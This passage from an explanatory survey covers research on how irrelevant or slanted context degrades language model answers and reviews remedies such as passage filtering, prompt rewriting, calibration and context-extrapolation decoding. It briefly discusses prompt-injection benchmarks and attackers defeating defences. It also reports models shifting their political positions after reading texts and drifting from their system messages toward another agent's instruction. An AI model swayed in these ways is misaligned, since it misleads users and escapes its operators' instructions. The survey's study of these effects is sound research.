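| An example split into smaller questions | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 18.0 |
| An example solved with a Python program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 5.0 |
| No example, only a request to think step by step | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 1.0 |

The instruction helped with all four prompts, but not much. In the first row it regained 5.4 of the 22.6 lost points, the largest share in the table. The last column is a strict measure because each problem had about 40 versions, and an error in any of them counts as a failure.

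With the step-by-step example, accuracy was 63.1% when the sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was on a different topic. Sentences about a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem lowered accuracy more than sentences about strangers. The size of the number in the sentence mattered less.

Codex could still solve nearly all of these problems, but the distraction changed which solution greedy decoding produced. When Codex sampled 20 solutions to each problem, at least one was correct 99.7% of the time, and taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%.

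The loss probably looks somewhat larger because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. Accuracy therefore started high, and the added sentence had little room to improve it. But this can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy for the prompt without an example started at 44% and still fell to 29%. A later benchmark, *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), supports the main finding. It used synthetic arithmetic problems with precisely controlled distractors, and the distractors affected both which reasoning steps the models chose and their arithmetic.

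### Stable accuracy, different answers

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Adding irrelevant text before the questions turns 4 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 80%, but 8 results have changed. A developer who compares only accuracy will conclude that the text had no effect.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found that this happens in recent models. For each question $i$, they estimated the probability of a correct answer when the question stood alone, $s_{i0}$, and with each of $M$ irrelevant texts in front of it, $s_{i1}$ to $s_{iM}$. The change for that question is

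$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

The change in accuracy is the average of $\Delta_i$ over all questions, so gains and losses cancel. *Instability* is the average of $|\Delta_i|$, which counts both. *Worst-tail degradation* is the average loss among the 10% of questions with the largest losses. In the invented example, the change in accuracy is 0 and instability is 8%. Worst-tail degradation is 40%, because four of the worst ten questions went from right to wrong and the other six stayed the same.

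The irrelevant texts were made of *pseudo-words*, random strings of three to eight letters such as "grfogdm" and "qzdk". Zhang and colleagues put each 10,000-token text in a separate user message before the question. They used ten such texts and up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA contain multiple-choice questions, and those in GPQA cover graduate-level science. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many fields, and SimpleQA has questions about single facts. Most of the eight models ran without reasoning, and the two whose reasoning can't be switched off ran at the lowest setting.

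The table shows the MMLU-Pro results as percentages. The gains and losses are calculated from the change in accuracy and the instability, assuming that random variation adds as much to the gains as to the losses.

| Model | Accuracy, question alone | Change in accuracy | Gains | Losses | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
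| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

On 100 such questions, GPT-4.1 would on average gain about two right answers and lose about two. These totals are sums of changes in probability, not all of which are complete flips. A question that GPT-4.1 answers correctly 90% of the time when asked alone and 60% of the time when asked after the pseudo-words adds 0.3 to the losses.

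GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models without reasoning. Its accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, and its instability was at most 4.9%. By contrast, DeepSeek lost 5.9 points of accuracy on SimpleQA, and Gemini gained 8.5 points on GPQA from 10,000 tokens of random letters. Mistral had the highest worst-tail figure, 53.2% on GPQA.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so a developer can't find one model's fragile questions by testing another. Questions that judge models flagged as ambiguous were no more likely to change than others. GPT-5.4's answers changed more on questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, which fits the idea that answers change most easily when a model is nearly undecided. That correlation was modest (0.21), and the model's uncertainty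 did not predict whether the text would help or harm.

GPT-5.4's answers to 22 / 2 + 9 show how adding pseudo-words to the prompt can flip an answer. The model began its answer with 19 both with and without the pseudo-words. Without them, it then worked out that 11 + 9 is 20 and corrected itself, but with them it wrote that 11 + 9 is 19. GPT-5.5 classified 62% of the errors that the added text introduced on MMLU-Pro as calculation errors.

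Contextual entrainment can't easily explain these changes. Almost none of the pseudo-words appear in the questions or the answers, so a tendency to copy from the prompt would not favour one answer over another.

### Separating real changes from luck

A model that samples its answers will sometimes give both right and wrong answers to the same prompt. If it gets a question right half the time, two batches of 20 answers to that prompt will differ in accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on average. Instability is calculated from the size of each change, regardless of sign, so these random differences add up instead of canceling out.

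Zhang and colleagues therefore asked each question 20 times alone and 20 times with pseudo-words, twice with each of the ten texts. To estimate how much instability would appear if the pseudo-words had no effect, they drew both batches at random from the 20 answers to the plain question and averaged the result over 1,000 repetitions. They then subtracted this average from the observed instability. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the observed instability was 6.7% and chance accounted for 2.1 points, which leaves the 4.6% in the table. For GPT-5.5, the observed instability was 4.6%, and chance accounted for almost half of it.

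A question can land in the worst tenth through bad luck. To check for this, the researchers picked the worst questions using half of the answers and measured the loss in the other half, where that luck doesn't carry over. GPT-5.4 still lost 29.0 points on these questions and GPT-5.5 lost 12.0, slightly more than in the table. The same held for all eight models on MMLU-Pro. Changes measured in one half also correlated with changes in the other, at 0.60 to 0.87 for the same benchmark.

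The changes are therefore real, and the published figures may be too low because each question's change is an average over ten texts. If one text makes a question easier and another makes it harder, the two effects cancel in the average, but a user sees the effect of only one prompt.

### Length, reasoning and training

Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to cause measurable instability. In GPT-5.4, worst-tail degradation kept growing as the text got longer, up to 10,000 tokens, while in GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Length also changed which questions were affected. In GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A test with a short irrelevant text is therefore a poor predictor of which questions a long one will affect.

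Zhang and colleagues also compared the effects of adding random real tokens, web pages, and a conversation in which the model had answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. All three caused instability in GPT-5.4, and the conversation caused the most, probably because it looked most like the task. The three kinds of text affected some of the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro. Some questions thus seem fragile for a particular model, while the size of the effect depends on what the added text contains.

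Reasoning before answering helped considerably. When GPT-4.1 had to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%. Its accuracy rose by only about three points, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the improvement. In GPT-5.4, even the lowest reasoning setting sharply reduced both measures, but raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. At the high setting, calculation errors had largely disappeared, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

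Reasoning helped less with recalled facts. On SimpleQA, step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4.1's worst-tail degradation only from 11.8% to 7.6%, perhaps because a model can check a sum by redoing it but can't check a fact it hasn't learned.

Further training often made models less stable. The researchers followed Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published versions from many points in its training. Instability appeared during the first stage, as the model learnt to answer the questions at all. Later, training on example responses changed accuracy only modestly but raised instability substantially. The next stage, which trained the model to favour the better of two responses, raised both. Two other families showed the same pattern:

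| Model | Accuracy (%) | Instability (%) | Worst-tail degradation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 72.5 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after further training | 73.8 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B, base | 58.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B, instruction-tuned | 78.5 | 8.4 | 40.7 |

For these models, Zhang and colleagues added 1,000 tokens of text and used the probability of the correct option directly. The result may arise because training makes a model's probabilities more extreme, though they did not test this. A change of answer would then move the probability from, say, 0.95 to 0.05 instead of from 0.6 to 0.4. In the tests on repeated facts, by contrast, instruction-tuned models usually lost less accuracy than base models.

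### Distractors that resemble the task

Longer prompts usually also contain different material, so comparing them with short prompts does not isolate the effect of length. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) kept a reasoning problem fixed and changed one feature of its surroundings at a time. Their benchmark, CogLoadBench, has three kinds of problem. *Math* problems are arithmetic stories, *context* problems require following a chain such as "A becomes B, B transforms to C", and *analogy* problems require inferring a hidden rule from a few examples. The prompt surrounds the target problem with others of the same kind and repeats the target question at the end. The researchers averaged accuracy across five open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

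Adding more problems barely changed accuracy on math and context at first, but quickly lowered it on analogy. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model can ignore an extra arithmetic story, while each extra analogy gives examples of a rule that might be the right one.

They then kept the number of problems the same and made the distractors more similar to the target. A math distractor, for example, shared the target's topic but needed a different operation. This lowered accuracy on the math problems and especially on the analogy problems, although the prompts were about as long as before. It did not lower accuracy on the context problems, where the names in the question identify the right chain. Together with Shi and colleagues' result for on-topic sentences, this suggests that irrelevant text does the most harm when the model could mistake it for part of the problem.

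In another test, the models had to do a second task alongside the target question. They had to remember a sequence of three words, count a keyword or do some arithmetic. The table gives the accuracy on the target question in per cent:

| Problem | No second task | Remembering words | Counting | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 88.3 | 88.5 | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| Context | 97.2 | 95.9 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
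| Analogy | 45.0 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 38.6 |

Most of these losses are smaller than those from reordering the text. Shuffling the statements of all the problems together reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 55.1% on math and from 49.7% to 18.5% on analogy, even though the statements and correct answers stayed the same. A user who pastes notes into a prompt in a confusing order may therefore lose more accuracy than one who includes a few unnecessary paragraphs.

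The results cover fairly small models and include only average accuracy, in which gains and losses can cancel out. It is unknown whether larger models that reason before answering would lose as much accuracy from shuffling.

### Opinions after a long conversation

Benchmark questions have right answers that the added text doesn't affect. Opinions are harder to judge, because a conversation or a book may contain good reasons to change them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them something to do, and asked again. In the debate condition, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to comply with a risky request. In the reading condition, a model read political texts of up to 80,000 words and then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control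 and single-use plastics. In the research condition, it searched for material about such texts and summarised it. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed:

| Model | After debate | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
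| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

The debate figures are the largest but the weakest evidence of distraction, because a model that changes its position after being shown the opposing argument may be doing what a user would want. The reading figures are more relevant, since the task was to summarise a text and adopting its politics was not part of that task.

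Geng and colleagues did not subtract from these percentages the changes that would occur if a model answered the same question twice. Some of the changes also went in opposite directions. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers after reading, but its share of conservative answers rose by only 7.2 points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 after progressive ones. Overall, stated positions tended to move towards the politics of the text, which random variation would not produce.

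The models' actions changed too, though not always to the same extent as their stated positions. In one test, a model had to approve or deny applicants at a simulated border checkpoint, and a second model judged which view of immigration its decisions reflected. After reading, Gemini changed 13.0% of its stated positions and 25.6% of its actions.

Models often changed more when they were given more text, but not always. In conversations with a model that tried to persuade them, GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated positions within the first few rounds, while their actions kept changing up to the tenth. With conservative texts, the number of changed positions generally grew as the amount of text increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With progressive texts, any change usually came early, and more reading added little.

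To test whether specific passages were responsible, the researchers replaced the sentences most closely related to each survey topic with "[redacted content]". After conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of the cases chosen for this test, both with the full text and with the 200 most relevant sentences redacted. Geng and colleagues conclude that the general slant of a text matters more than particular facts in it. But Grok also changed its position in 90% of cases when given only the 50 most relevant sentences, so a long text wasn't necessary either. Each percentage is based on about 30 comparisons, with three texts and ten topics on each side. A control with a neutral text of the same length would show how much of the change comes from length alone.

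### System instructions that fade

A long conversation can also weaken an instruction that nobody has argued against. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, let two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system message. One might be told to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the message to the French speaker with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and used a program to check whether the reply was in French. The test questions were never part of the original conversation, so they could not affect later rounds.

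In 200 conversations between two copies of Llama-2-70B-chat, Li and colleagues found that the model gradually stopped following its system message. They found the same problem in GPT-3.5. The Llama model also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which was not in its prompt and which it could only pick up from the style of the replies. After removing the other copy's instruction, Li and colleagues concluded that it had not caused the drift.

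They suspected that the system message was losing attention. They added up the attention weights on its tokens:

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i \in \text{system message}} \alpha_{t,i}$$

Here $\alpha_{t,i}$ is a head's attention weight on token $i$ when the model generates the token after position $t$. If a head spread its attention evenly, the share on a 100-token system message would fall smoothly, from 10% after 1,000 tokens to 5% after 2,000. In the head the paper shows, from the smaller Llama-2-7B, the share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The length of the conversation alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's own text stays close to what the context already contains, while the other speaker's messages add new material that competes for attention.

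Li and colleagues' remedy, *split-softmax*, increases the attention on the system message while the model generates text, without retraining. If the system message's share of attention has dropped to 0.05 and the method raises it to 0.15, the share for the rest of the conversation falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Too strong an increase could make the model follow its system message but respond poorly to the user, so they compared methods by how much performance each lost for a given gain in stability. They report that split-softmax gave a better trade-off than repeating the system message before every user message or using *classifier-free guidance*, which runs the model with and without the system message and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

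This comparison supports the idea that attention to the system message matters, but it doesn't prove that fading attention caused the drift. Extra attention might improve instruction-following even in the first round, before attention has faded. Like masking heads, the method requires access to the model's internals.

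## What can be done through the prompt, decoding or training?

Masking attention heads and boosting attention to the system message both require access to a model's internals. Users without that access can still change the prompt. Those who can see the token scores can also change *decoding*, the step that chooses a token from those scores, and those who have the weights can train the model further. The simplest remedy, adding an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, helped Codex only a little. Other remedies delete the unwanted text, correct for its effect on the scores, or train the model to ignore it.

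### Checking whether a passage supports the answer

Many applications search a collection of documents for each question and put the passages they find into the prompt, but the search can return the wrong passage. Without any passages, Llama-2-13B correctly named the actor who plays Jason in the television series *General Hospital*. It got the answer wrong when the prompt included a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character called Cooper.

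Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, tested a filter for such passages. It relies on a *natural language inference* model, which judges whether one text follows from another:

1. The language model answers the question twice, once with the passage and once without it.
2. The inference model estimates the probability that the question and the answer given with the passage follow from the passage.
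3. If this probability is at least 0.5, the application uses the answer given with the passage. Otherwise it uses the other one.

The inference model has only 407 million parameters, so most of the extra computation comes from answering twice. The table shows Llama-2-13B's scores on five sets of questions. The scoring rules differ between sets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Questions | No passage | Top search result | Top result, filtered | Random passage | Random passage, filtered |
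|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (single facts) | 29.6 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| 2WikiMQA (several facts combined) | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle (several facts combined) | 47.4 | 68.0 | 55.9 | 39.5 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA (unstated reasoning steps) | 65.6 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| Fermi (rough estimates) | 27.7 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 22.1 | 27.7 |

With random passages, the filter restored every score to what it was without a passage. It also removed the small losses that even the top search result caused on StrategyQA and Fermi. But it removed much of the benefit of good passages too. On 2WikiMQA, the top search results raised the score by 24.0 points without the filter and by only 7.9 with it.

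The filter rejects so many passages because a passage must entail the answer, not just be relevant. On 2WikiMQA, it gave the top search result an entailment probability below one third for 83% of the questions, although the passages raised accuracy on those questions by 12 points. Yoran and colleagues examined 25 examples per dataset in which the filter gave a low probability and the passage had led to the right answer. In about half of them, the inference model was wrong. In at least a third of the others, the answer was right but didn't follow from the passage alone, and the language model may have supplied the missing part from its own knowledge. The sentence about Russian that helped Llama-3.1-8B name the language of Argentina would also fail this test, because nothing about Argentina follows from it.

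A simpler filter that rejects only answers the model seems to have copied from a doubtful passage would miss many errors. Yoran and colleagues looked at Natural Questions items that the model answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with one. The wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of cases when the passage was a low-ranked search result, but in only 37% when it was random. Copying can therefore explain at most those shares of the errors.

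The worked examples in the prompt also affect how much irrelevant passages mislead the model. When the final question came with random passages, the score on Natural Questions was 28.2 if the examples contained no passages, but 17.2 if each example came with its top search result. Examples with search results seem to teach the model to rely on whatever passage it gets. Leaving passages out of the examples gave better results on average even when the final question came with the top search result.

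### Having the model rewrite the prompt

The inference filter accepts or rejects all the retrieved text for a question at once, but often only one sentence is unwanted. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, have the model rewrite the prompt without the irrelevant or opinionated parts, then answer from the new version alone. One arithmetic problem about Mary's candy includes the irrelevant fact that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Llama-2-70B-chat included the books in its equation and concluded that Mary had 328 pieces of candy. When it rewrote the problem first, it left out the sentence about Max and got the right answer, 25.

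The main test used 200 factual questions, each with a hint from the user. The hint suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one or rejected the right one, and the user always said they weren't sure. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-2-70B-chat. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows how much of the accuracy lost to the hints each method recovered.

| What the model received | Accuracy (%) | Share of loss recovered |
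|---|---|---|
| Question with hint | 62.8 | 0% |
| Question with hint and a request for an unbiased answer | 71.7 | 46% |
| Original prompt and rewritten version together | 74.5 | 61% |
| Rewritten version only | 80.3 | 91% |
| Question that never had a hint | 82.0 | 100% |

Keeping the original text next to the rewritten version lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, so the hint still influenced the answer after the model had produced a version without it. Leaving out the full method's request for an unbiased answer made little difference to overall accuracy. Asking the model to think step by step did not help, whereas reasoning helped GPT-4.1 a lot when the added text was random letters. The models are years apart, and a user's guess at the answer is a more plausible basis for reasoning than a string of letters.

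Rewriting the prompt raised accuracy on GSM-IC arithmetic problems from 51.7% to 61.3% when the irrelevant sentence was on the same topic as the problem. With the dataset's random distractors, accuracy rose by about 12 points. An instruction to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve accuracy.

Rewriting the prompt deletes good hints along with bad ones. The average of 62.8% depends on the mix of hints, two thirds of which pushed the model away from the right answer. When the model received both the hint and the request for an unbiased answer, it scored 92% with a correct suggestion and 38% with an incorrect one, compared with 82% without any hint. If every hint suggested an answer, keeping the hints would improve accuracy only if more than about four in five were right. Deleting them is probably better for a tutor who expects wrong guesses from students, but a doctor's assistant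 that deletes the doctor's suspicion may lose the best evidence in the prompt.

It can also be unclear whether the answer to a rewritten prompt is better. In another test, the model commented on an argument that the user claimed to like, dislike, have written or not have written. GPT-4 rated the sentiment of each comment from −5 to 5. The ratings averaged 2.77 points from neutral when the prompt included the user's remark, 2.0 when the original prompt had no remark, and 1.18 after rewriting. Rewriting made the comments more neutral than leaving out the remark did, perhaps because it also removed loaded language from the argument. A user who wants to know whether an argument is bad would not necessarily prefer the most neutral comment.

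The extra computation depends on how much text the model has to keep. To rewrite a 10,000-token report with few deletions, it must generate nearly 10,000 tokens before it starts on the answer. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest having it generate only the parts to leave out. That would also reduce copying errors, since they noticed that weaker models sometimes cut off the end of a long text. Strong priors can cause copying errors too. For example, a model might change "prios" to "priors" while rewriting, which alters the evidence. The rewriting model also still reads the unwanted text, so a command in an email could influence what it deletes.

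An application can remove some cues without using a model. Before asking for an American summary of a British report, it could convert the report's spelling with a word list. The model would then have no British spellings to copy, although a careless list would also change proper names, such as "Labour Party" to "Labor Party".

### Measuring the prompt's bias on an empty input

Worked examples often both describe the task and distort the answer, so deleting them isn't an option. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, asked GPT-3 to label film reviews as positive or negative after four labelled examples. The accuracy of a version with 2.7 billion parameters ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending only on the order of the examples. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the examples or came near the end. After three positive examples followed by a negative one,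 it labelled nearly 90% of the reviews as negative.

The same thing happened with factual questions. After four examples, half of the model's answers (50.2%) repeated one of the example answers, although such a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. The model overused the answer from the last example by 16.1 percentage points and the one from the first example by 8.5. Contextual entrainment would produce this kind of excess repetition, and the larger excess for the last example suggests that recent answers had more influence.

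Zhao and colleagues' remedy, *contextual calibration*, measures the bias by replacing the review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". Such an input gives no reason to prefer either label, but after one negative and one positive example GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. The method divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the empty input:

$$q_i \propto \frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{empty}}}$$

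Suppose a real review gets 0.55 for "Positive" and 0.45 for "Negative". Dividing these by the empty-input probabilities, 0.618 and 0.382, gives 0.89 and 1.18, which rescale to 0.43 and 0.57. The corrected label is "Negative" because the review moved the odds towards "Negative", even though "Positive" remained more likely before the correction. The corrected log-odds equal the shift $S$ from the empty input to the review. Domain conditional PMI, the correction for answers with several wordings, divides probabilities in the same way.

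Calibration helped most where the model was doing badly. With no examples in the prompt, it raised the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 43.9% to 73.9% on classifying news stories and from 22.0% to 59.7% on sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes. With four examples, accuracy on news rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and its standard deviation across sets of examples fell from 10.9 to 1.3 points. On film reviews with eight examples, where the model already scored 95.6%, calibration made no real difference.

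Calibration adds very little computation, because one measurement can be reused for every review that is paired with the same examples. The choice of empty input affects accuracy. In a test with one example in the prompt, accuracy on film reviews was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the empty input was "the" and 79.4% when it was "the man." Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs to reduce this dependence.

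Calibration assumes that each label is correct about equally often. If nine in ten reviews are positive, some preference for "Positive" is justified, and the correction removes it. Calibration also corrects only bias that is present for every input. If one review contains an irrelevant sentence that misleads the model, the measurement on "N/A" won't show this effect. For answers longer than a single label, Zhao and colleagues calibrated only the first token. They report results for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate instruction-tuned chat models.

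### Exaggerating the effect of the instruction

When a familiar phrase overrides an instruction, the instruction has often moved the probabilities in the right direction, only not far enough. Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Problem of Strong Priors in LMs with Context Extrapolation*, measure this movement and extend it. They run the model on the original prompt and on a deliberately weakened prompt, usually the same text without the task description. If $L_O$ and $L_W$ are a token's logits under the two prompts, the new logit is

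$$L = L_O + \alpha\,(L_O - L_W)$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary decoding, and a larger $\alpha$ exaggerates the instruction's effect more.

Suppose a user wants a summary in American spelling, but the report uses so much British spelling that the log-odds of "organization" against "organisation" are only −0.5. Without the spelling instruction they are −2.0, so the instruction raises them by 1.5. Adding this difference once more ($\alpha = 1$) gives +1.0, which raises the probability of "organization" from 0.38 to 0.73. With $\alpha = 2$, the log-odds become 2.5 and the probability 0.92.

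Douglas and colleagues give an example from GPT-2, in which the prompt asks for the alphabet without H and supplies the letters up to G. The logit of "H" is −74.8 and that of "I", the right answer, is −77.8. Without the instruction, they are −68.1 and −73.8. The instruction lowers both logits, but it also reduces the lead of "H" from 5.7 to 3.0, a relative gain of 2.7 for "I". Adding this gain once more still leaves "H" ahead by 0.3, but adding it four times ($\alpha = 4$, the value in the paper) puts "I" ahead by 7.8.

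The formula follows from a simple model of what goes wrong. Suppose the probabilities $p_M$ that the model gives are a blend of the right distribution $p_C$, which takes the whole prompt into account, and a distribution $p_L$ driven by the nearby text:

$$p_M \propto p_C^{\,\gamma}\; p_L^{\,1-\gamma}$$

Solving for the right distribution gives

$$p_C \propto p_M^{\,1+\alpha}\; p_L^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

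In logits, this is the formula above with the weakened prompt's distribution in place of $p_L$. If the right distribution has a weight of $\gamma = 1/2$ in the blend, recovering it requires $\alpha = 1$; if its weight is $1/3$, $\alpha = 2$. In practice $\gamma$ is unknown, and the weakened prompt's distribution only approximates $p_L$. Setting $\alpha$ too large also amplifies random errors in the logits.

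The method also works only if the instruction has some effect on the model's predictions. Douglas and colleagues define a strong prior as text that leads to nearly the same predictions with and without the task description. If the predictions are exactly the same, $L_O - L_W$ is zero and no value of $\alpha$ changes them.

They tested eleven models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and several OpenAI models, on three tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize and one of their own, which asks for variations on common sequences. With $\alpha = 2$, the probability of a correct completion improved in 41 of the 44 combinations of model and task. The table shows averages over the eleven models, calculated from the paper's figures for each model:

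| Task | Ordinary decoding (%) | $\alpha = 1$ (%) | $\alpha = 2$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 69.0 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 8.0 | 16.2 | 22.7 |
| Redefine | 57.1 | 69.7 | 73.0 |
| Variations on common sequences | 20.7 | 29.2 | 37.8 |

The overall gain at $\alpha = 2$ is about 15 percentage points. The paper gives an average gain of 10 points in one place and 30 in another, but neither matches its detailed results. Two of the three failures were on Pattern Match Suppression, where GPT-2 Medium fell from 5.1% to 2.3% and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct from 28.5% to 24.4%. For Prompt Injection and Redefine, values of $\alpha$ above 2 often worsened results.

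All four tasks were chosen because models tend to fail them, so they don't show what happens to prompts that the model already handles well. An application that can't detect which prompts contain a strong prior would have to use the method on every prompt. The Prompt Injection items are also simple demonstrations, and an attacker who knew about the method could design text to defeat it.

Someone has to split the prompt into the task description and the rest. Douglas and colleagues did this with a fixed text pattern for each dataset, which wouldn't work for free-form conversation. They also tried leaving the prompt whole and weakening it with an extra message telling the model to consider only the most recent instructions, but at $\alpha = 2$ this raised the average score by less than 1 point.

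### The same arithmetic in favour of a document

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, use the same arithmetic to make a model rely more on a document. One of their examples is a prompt that lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022 and asks how many there are. LLaMA still answered two, apparently because its training data was older than the third win. Their method, *context-aware decoding*, runs the model with the document $c$ and without it, and samples the next token from

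$$\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid c, x) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid x)\big]$$

This formula adds $\alpha$ times the context-induced shift $\Delta(y)$ to each token's log-probability, before rescaling. Douglas and colleagues use the same formula, and the methods differ only in which part of the prompt they leave out of the second run. Leaving out a part, such as the instruction or the document, strengthens its influence on the output. Classifier-free guidance strengthens a system message in the same way.

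The next table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers with ordinary decoding and with $\alpha = 1$. In NQ-Swap, a random name replaces the right answer in the document, and the model should answer with that name.

| Model | Memo Trap | NQ-Swap | Natural Questions with original document |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 28.4 → 41.0 | 14.7 → 29.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 |
| GPT-Neo-20B | 37.1 → 57.3 | 16.1 → 36.8 | 22.8 → 32.1 |
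| LLaMA-30B | 25.8 → 50.6 | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL (11B) | 82.0 → 88.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

In Memo Trap, the second run omitted the instruction to end a quotation with an unusual word, so this column effectively tests strong-prior extrapolation. It extends Douglas and colleagues' results to a task they did not include. The gains are much smaller for FLAN-T5, the only instruction-tuned model in the table, which already followed most of the instructions.

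FLAN-T5 also got slightly worse on the unaltered questions. Shi, Han and colleagues attribute this to the model having been trained on that dataset, in which case it would have had less to gain from the document. A later paper, *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), is about preventing regressions in text generated from a context.

A model scores well on NQ-Swap by repeating false statements from the prompt, but Liu and Chu's experiments counted the same behaviour as an error. Both choices are reasonable, because a model that summarises a document should report what the document contains, while a model that answers a factual question should not rely on every sentence that precedes it. The arithmetic can't distinguish these cases because it strengthens the influence of whatever text the second run leaves out.

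The bank balance example shows how badly a wrong choice of $\alpha$ can turn out. With the sentence about $1,622 in the prompt, GPT-4o's log-odds for 1,622 metres against the correct height were 0.75, and without it they were −4.95. If an application treated the sentence as a trusted document and used $\alpha = 1$, the log-odds would rise to 6.45 and the wrong height would get a probability of 99.8%. With $\alpha = -0.5$, which halves the sentence's influence, the wrong height would get 11%. With $\alpha = -1$, the formula gives the prediction without the sentence, so the application could simply delete the sentence instead.

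An $\alpha$ between −1 and 0 might suit text that is useful but has too much influence, such as worked examples or retrieved passages of uncertain value. A person or another model would still have to identify that text and decide how far to trust it. Reducing the text's influence on every token can also weaken the useful part. For example, a user who asks for an American summary of a British report wants the report to determine the facts but not the spelling, and a negative $\alpha$ would weaken its influence on both.

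Each of these methods needs two runs of the model for every token, although the second prompt can be much shorter. They also need the logits of the candidate tokens. Douglas and colleagues used only the five most likely tokens that OpenAI's service returned at the time. Extrapolation can't recover the right answer if it isn't among the returned tokens.

### Training on useless passages

Training can teach a model to decide for itself whether to follow a passage in its prompt, for familiar kinds of text. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on questions that were each preceded by a passage. The passage was equally often the top search result, a low-ranked result or the result for a different question, and the target was always the right answer. A model does badly on such data if it either follows every passage or ignores them all.

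The researchers used about 400 to 1,000 questions per dataset, and training took at most 3.5 hours on one graphics processor. For questions that combine several facts, a larger OpenAI model wrote the intermediate steps. In the single-fact dataset, the researchers removed questions that this larger model couldn't answer, because a random passage gives no help with them and training on them could teach the smaller model to make up answers.

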